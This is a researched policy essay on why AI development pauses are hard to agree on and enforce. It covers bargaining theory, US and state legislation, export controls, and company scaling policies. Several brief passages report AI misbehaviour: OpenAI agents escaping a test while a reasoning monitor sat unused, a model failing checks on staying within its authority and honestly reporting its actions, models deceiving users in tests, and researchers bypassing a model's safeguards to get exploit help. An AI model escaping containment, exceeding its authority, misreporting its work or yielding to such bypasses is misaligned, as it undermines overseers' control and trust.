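Here g is how much more a state gets each year from its favourite deal than from the other. c₁ and c₂ are the yearly losses from having no deal, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a low r means they care a lot about later years.

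Fearon sets g at 1 and both costs at 5. If r is 10 per cent, the average delay is one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within the first year. If r falls to 2 per cent, the average delay rises to five years and that chance drops to 18 per cent. Patient states hold out longer because they would enjoy the better terms for longer, and because a year without a deal matters less to them.

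Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. He thought the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Fearon uses such cases to argue against Downs and colleagues. If weak enforcement were the main reason arms agreements were shallow, leaders should have been frustrated by it and looked for ways to improve it, but Downs and colleagues do not show that they were.

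States are likely to settle faster when they expect a deal to matter only briefly, so a fixed-term pause should be easier to agree on than an open-ended one. An open-ended pause may be harder to end once it exists, but a reluctant government that foresees this has more reason to fight over its terms at the start.

Fearon's model is limited because it allows only two possible deals. When states can split the difference, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay. Fearon supports his argument with cases but doesn't test it systematically. He also notes that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce, and may sign something vague for political purposes. A vague declaration on AI could therefore reflect doubts about verification as well as disagreement over terms.

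### The case for "none"

If haggling over details delays or dilutes an agreement, a rule with no details to haggle over has an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling made this case in a passage on limited war that the blog Isegoria reprints in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Enemies could in principle have agreed to use poison gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But "no gas" was the one rule that each side could expect the other to think of without discussing it. Schelling asks of nuclear weapons, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?", because a rule that permits some has no obvious stopping point.

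Schelling called such an obvious meeting point a focal point. A retreating army may be able to make a stand at a river because both sides see it as the natural place to stop. Focal points also help when the two sides can talk, and Fearon accepts that they might speed up agreement.

A full pause has an advantage over a licence when the parties could accept either but cannot settle the licence's details. Two governments that want to license training runs have to agree on which tests count, who judges the results and how much risk is acceptable. An approved run can also hide a forbidden one in the same data centre. If all large training runs are banned, inspectors only have to establish that one is happening.

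Most proposed AI pauses allow training below a compute limit and let companies keep running their existing models, so they are closer to partial restrictions than to total bans. A limit of 10^26 operations is no more natural a stopping point than 2 × 10^26, and a panel that keeps lowering the limit as algorithms improve would reopen the argument over where to set it each time.

Even a simple rule fails if a necessary party rejects it. A halt that applied equally to the United States and China would freeze the American lead. If China preferred no agreement to that, the strictest agreement it would sign might be a licensing regime that let it catch up under inspection.

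### Few states, but one defector may be enough

Only a few states can build frontier AI, which helps. With two countries, Barrett's formula always gives a stable group of two, because c must lie between b and 2b for the dilemma to exist. If b is 1 and c is 1.5, both join and each gets 0.5. Neither gains by leaving, as long as the other would notice and stop holding back too.

A third country changes this, because it would get 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls the difference between two and three players "huge". He explains that trade sanctions on outsiders can make each country want to join if enough others do. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside a pause might work this way. In this example, the refusal would have to lower the third country's payoff from staying out by more than 0.5.

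The model also fits AI badly because it assumes that each country that carries on deprives the others of only b, so that a treaty among three countries out of ten still does some good. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, a pause that nine countries kept and one broke might do no good at all. A government that understood this danger would no longer want to free-ride, because leaving the pause could destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy. But every party would have to trust all the others. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, a pause between two countries would have about a 90 per cent chance of holding, and a pause among ten only about 60 per cent.

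Governments would also have to agree on where the danger begins. The climate paper *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known threshold for catastrophe can make countries want to hold back if enough others do. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, and that participants in their experiments were then unlikely to cooperate. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so each government can tell itself that one more training run will be safe.

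## How domestic politics weakens a pause

A government that wants a pause has to win over its own officials, legislators and companies as well as its foreign rivals. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a pause would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But each company could sensibly spend millions fighting the pause, while few people would do more than sign a petition over $100. The benefit is also hard to campaign on, because it consists mostly of disasters avoided.

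AI investors spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill.

Officials who oppose a pause can also point to the race with China. They can use this argument against mild measures as well as strict ones, by claiming that even a short delay would help China.

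Many people can also block a bill. In Washington, it has to get through committees and both houses of Congress, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then past the president and the courts. Each can stop the bill or demand changes, but none can enact it alone. The same obstacles protect existing rules, because opponents of state AI laws need Congress to override those laws.

### The executive order of June 2026

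In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find security flaws in widely used software. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials then compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, but the draft order officials had ready in May gave nobody that power over AI and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Instead, developers could volunteer to show their most advanced models to the government up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

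President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, with technology executives around him, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the order's opponents succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

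Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want anything "to get in the way of that lead", Axios reported. The draft would not have stopped any training runs, and companies could have ignored it.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft, without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* cuts the review period from 90 days to 30 but keeps the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing. The bigger retreat, from something like an FDA to a voluntary review, had happened before May.

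The objections probably led to the shorter review, but the reported complaints were mostly about regulation in general. Axios also heard more specific worries, including that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves. O'Brien (2026) suggested in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry.

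The companies wanted different things. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the voluntary system, which officials from several agencies had spent weeks negotiating. A company that already tests its models thoroughly loses little by showing them to the government, and gains an official endorsement that a less careful rival lacks. PPC Land also cites Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, who expected the leading laboratories to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Olson's theory explains why a few companies had so much influence, but it doesn't predict which of them would win.

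Developers cannot opt out of one part of the order, which tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to assess the hacking abilities of AI models (Breaking Defense, 2026). But under the order, they can still legally release a model that the NSA rates as dangerous.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department told one company that it needed a licence.

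Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners and had the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

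Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including several much weaker ones. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also changed its safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

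The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic also promised the government staff to help with testing, compute for joint research, and earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

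The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

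The letter also affected companies that had not received it. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, whatever the June order says. The centre, a liberal think tank and harsh critic of Trump, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that a president could use secret rules to favour friends and punish enemies. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time.

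Policy therefore became stricter after the order, at least for a few weeks. A new law needs many people's consent, but a government that already has emergency powers, or is willing to stretch them, can act in a day and reverse its decision just as quickly. Anthropic could continue training models throughout the June controls, so they were not a pause in development.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

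State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate AI development without pausing it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, and it would have required their developers to guard against catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. In August, as the bill went through the Assembly's appropriations committee, Wiener accepted amendments that removed some of the developers' duties, including some amendments suggested by Anthropic. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

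OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill. Newsom wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He turned to a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 emphasised transparency. Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

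| Duty or power | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, and developers must publish it |
| No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
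| Dedicated regulator | A new state division | A smaller board | Dropped |
| Perjury charges for false safety statements | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
| Fines before any harm occurs | Yes | Only if a threat is imminent | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The most important loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the rule against releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under SB 1047, the state could have gone to court if it disagreed with a developer's judgement of that risk. Under SB 53, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, publishes its approach and has to follow it, so a company that openly accepted a high risk could comply. SB 53 did restore the state's power to fine a company before anyone is hurt, if the company breaks its disclosure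 duties.

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an AI office in its financial regulator, so its law is stricter than California's in those respects.

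The connection between SB 1047 and SB 53 is much clearer than the one between the 2023 pause letter and the White House commitments. The same senator wrote both bills, and the governor who vetoed the first signed the second, which was milder. In New York, companies and the governor could then point to California's law as a ready-made alternative, and it became the starting point for bargaining there.

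### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders tried twice in 2026 to write a halt into federal law. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building new data centres. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

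On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a broader bill, which combines several of the regimes that other proposals keep separate:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. It includes systems that someone could easily modify to do so.
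- **A conditional moratorium on other advanced AI.** Development would stop until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules and could review models.
- **Licensing after the moratorium.** Companies would submit plans before development and need final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).
- **Severe penalties.** Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
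- **International agreements.** The United States would seek a worldwide ban and use export controls to support it.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. This is a fair objection to the wording, since current models outperform most people on many tasks and sometimes deceive their users in tests. A court or the new department could read the definition more narrowly, but a company facing a corporate death penalty would not want to rely on that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

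Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

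The bill has not been weakened so far. Sanders asked for more in September than in March, and nobody has yet had to bargain with him for votes. If the bill lapses, it will have failed without giving way to a milder measure.

### What voters want and how much they care

Polls usually find that Americans favour slowing AI down, but the size of the majority depends on the question:

- In April 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Across several versions of the question, 58 to 61 per cent were in favour and 19 to 23 per cent were against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used its own wording and estimated 51 per cent support and 25 per cent opposition.
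- In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked people to choose between slowing AI development down and speeding it up. They chose slowing down by 72 per cent to 8.
- In spring 2025, Gallup offered a choice between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. People chose the rules by 80 per cent to 9.
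- In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

Gallup's result is the largest of the four, but it does not show support for a pause, because someone who wants safety testing and no halt would choose the rules. The Future of Life Institute's figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. None of these questions mentioned that China might continue if the United States stopped, which is the objection people would hear most often in a real campaign.

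Politicians also have to consider how many people would change their vote over AI. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked in 2025 about the most important problem facing the country. A legislator can safely ignore a large majority on an issue that few voters rank highly, especially if opponents of regulation are paying for advertisements.

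These figures may understate the pressure in 2026. Axios reported that Trump was trying to balance light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including within his own party. If AI becomes a leading issue for many voters, politicians will find it harder to favor a donor's specific preference over the public's broad one.

### Whether demanding a pause helps or hurts

Campaigners disagree about whether to ask for a pause that legislators are unlikely to pass. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that they should not, even if they care only about preventing catastrophe. He was responding to the data-centre bill in March, before the more ambitious one in September.

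Leicht first argues that the pause attracts left-wing populists such as Sanders and has won sympathy from right-wing ones such as Senator Josh Hawley, but that the moderates between them decide what passes. Moderates who want to look sensible can simply condemn the pause. He points out that Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were among those who rejected the March bill within hours, with insults such as "idiocy" and "China First".

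His second argument is that if the campaign for a pause succeeded, people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies would outnumber those worried about catastrophe, and so would decide which details to sacrifice. Politicians facing an election would pass a domestic moratorium and leave the difficult treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries that had not paused, where democratic governments had less control over them, which would make the partial victory worse than none. Leicht would rather start with transparency and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing, and use what the auditors learn to design narrower rules.

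The second argument depends on how easily AI development could move abroad. Leicht notes that democracies control most of the supply chain for frontier AI, which would make moving slower and more expensive, but he argues that supply chains shift over time and that a single country outside a treaty could become a haven. Supporters of a pause can answer that even a few years' delay would be valuable. The September bill also directs the government to seek an international ban, but its domestic pause would not depend on one, so this part of Leicht's criticism still applies.

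Supporters of a pause also argue that a radical demand makes moderate rules look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who developed the idea in the 1980s, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money as radical groups became more prominent. The effect can also be negative if people blame the whole movement for its most extreme members.

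*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group from the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group was radical but kept the description of the moderate group the same. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison.

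A radical agenda did not have this effect. A pause is a radical demand, but most of its supporters pursue it by ordinary means such as petitions, lawful protests and bills, so the experiments offer little support for the claim that asking for a pause helps the case for moderate regulation. They also measured support for organisations, not legislators' votes, and did not involve AI.

Studies of real protests are limited in the same way, since they too concern disruptive tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked a motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so something else could have caused both changes. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and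 Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them, so a radical group might help its moderate allies while damaging itself.

Leicht replies that the effect cannot work for AI because the pause movement has no moderate wing that shares its goals. That argument was stronger in March than in September, when Sanders and Casar unveiled their second bill. The Alliance for Secure AI credited them with "taking superintelligence seriously" but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. A moderate ally would say this, but it also fits Leicht's prediction that others would use the pause to show how reasonable they were. Representative Ro Khanna called the same day for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

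California offers evidence for both sides. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look mild, and Anthropic, which had given the first bill only cautious support, endorsed the second. Alternatively, legislators may have learned from the fight over SB 1047 to avoid anything stronger than disclosure. The expert report and a year of rapid AI progress also came between the two bills, so their order alone cannot show which side is right.

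## Why companies' own promises to pause bend

A company can promise to stop without waiting for a treaty or a law. Since 2023, the leading AI laboratories have published safety frameworks promising to stop training or releasing models if a model reaches a set danger level before the safeguards for that level are ready. Anthropic wrote when announcing its first framework that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability advances faster than safety. Anthropic (2023) limited the promise to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by a model.

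A promise to pause costs a company little until one of its models becomes dangerous. At that point the company would lose money by stopping, and it also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rule.

### How a conditional pause works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets danger levels, one of which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

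1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested. The trigger is a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, or six months of accumulated improvements.
2. If so, it runs fuller tests. If it cannot show that the model is safely below the danger level, it treats the model as having reached it.
3. The model then needs stronger protection against misuse and theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the protection is good enough.
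4. If it is not ready, they can approve interim measures that give the same assurance. Failing that, Anthropic withdraws the model, or deletes its parameters if it cannot secure them. It also pauses training of any equally capable model until its security meets the standard.

Outsiders had a small part in this. A yearly external review checked whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. The same two officials proposed policy changes, which the board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

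Anthropic both applies its own safety requirements and changes them. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop, and eight days later it activated that security standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It explained the removal by saying that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. Both explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic did not have to convince a regulator of either.

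### How the wording changed

| Framework | When work stops | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Training stops if safeguards fall behind capability | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | As above, with named safeguards for each danger level | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic delays if it clearly leads, or if all close rivals are demonstrably safer | No promise to stop |
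| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at "High" capability without safeguards, which "Critical" capability also requires during development | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards but must keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release at a danger level until an internal body accepts the safety case | Adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |

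OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from selling a model whose remaining risk was "high" and from further developing one whose remaining risk was "critical". In the first version of its own framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause release or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level too early.

The companies give similar reasons for their exceptions. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unsafe system would raise the risk everywhere and limit what OpenAI's safeguards could prevent. Google DeepMind argued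 that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

This reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. If three companies each add a little to a danger that the other two have already created, none of them has much reason to stop. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the rival slows the decline in safety standards, but it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to what the least careful developer does.

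Anthropic went further in February 2026 and replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and adding transparency. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported a company statement that also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

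Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected rivals to go ahead, before any had done so.

Difficulties with testing may also have contributed, because a promise that depends on a clear threshold is hard to keep when tests no longer give clear results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its danger levels, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

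*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update yet. Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. But the board could always change the policy, which had included a procedure for doing so.

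The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company still listed as current on 2 December, promises a delay if Anthropic has both a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to match its rivals if it has strong evidence that all of them can contain catastrophic risk.

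This resembles the trust game, but neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. Epoch AI's "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026) found OpenAI's best public model roughly level with Anthropic's, so a clear lead would be hard to establish.

The July version also narrowed the definition of "highly capable". Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. This could cross the threshold under the April wording, because progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but not under the July wording, because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate.

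But some of the oversight became stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These experts can publish their disagreements but cannot stop the model.

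### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not require. It postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

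Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Many came from the teams that make models more capable.

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. It had also built computing clusters with very limited access so that its models would be harder to steal.

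Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

Embedded outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic under the commitment it made in September. They have continuing access, unlike the experts who review a finished risk report. Anthropic's policy bars those experts from having a financial interest in the company and says they should not depend entirely on AI companies for income. Similar rules for embedded evaluators would partly answer Karpf's objection about who pays them, but not his objection that no government backs them.

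Anthropic's delay was a short, self-imposed halt to one training run, and much of the company's work continued. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could still use all the current models. Smaller internal research projects also continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). Anthropic can extend the delay if progress on safety disappoints, but it alone decides how much progress is enough. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's steps over time.

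Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after it announced the delay. The company had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion. One morning's rise is weak evidence that investors accepted the delay, since they may have liked the tighter security or been reacting to other news. They might also respond differently to a year-long halt.

Critics had asked for much more. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, the company had activated part of its scaling policy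 shortly before the share sale, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had criticised it for racing towards AI that builds itself.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to stop

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so AI companies may be unable to sign a contract to pause together, even if each would pause as long as the others did. Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The justices held that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

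A company is still free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and competitors are free to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The risk comes when one company privately agrees to delay because another has promised to.

Even public statements have led to a lawsuit. According to the Associated Press article "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives can favour the same policy without making one.

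Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may both be right about different activities. Companies can probably share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour under existing law, but a joint limit on training speed is much closer to what the law forbids.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A few dominant companies could abuse an exemption by using a joint slowdown to keep prices high or newcomers out. Guidance would reassure companies that want to cooperate on testing, but it could not protect an agreement that the law prohibits.

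Antitrust law therefore makes it safer for companies to agree on evaluators than on speed. The White House Accord fits that pattern, although the companies may not have wanted a speed limit anyway. An antitrust waiver would also not solve the problem of enforcement. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

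### Whether restraint pulls rivals upward

Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts new recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can create similar pressure. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

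In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large developers to have them. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had suggested the idea, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. By May 2025 all three companies' frameworks also had an exception in case rivals were careless.

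Companies have been less ready to copy each other's delays. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The commercial race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months before Claude went on sale.

OpenAI has also held back, but its clearest cases came before Anthropic's November delay. It paused training of stronger models after its agents escaped from a test in the summer of 2026, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME article. OpenAI admitted it had built a tool to monitor the models' reasoning but had not switched it on because it had underestimated the models.

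In September, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, reports that the model failed OpenAI's thresholds for staying within its authority and telling users honestly what it had done. Some analysts thought the decision made commercial sense, because an accident could bring lawsuits and drive away large customers. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched an always-on agent and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that nearly matched Astra at coding and using computers. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

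A frightening incident and failed tests explain these decisions better than Anthropic's example does. As of early December, no rival appeared to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay, but only a few days had passed.

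## How licensing and other middle regimes would work

A company that voluntarily delays a model can end the delay when it chooses, but under a licensing law it must wait for a public authority's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls this arrangement "approval regulation". Airliners and medicines already need such approval before they reach the public, and the proposals for AI borrow heavily from those industries.

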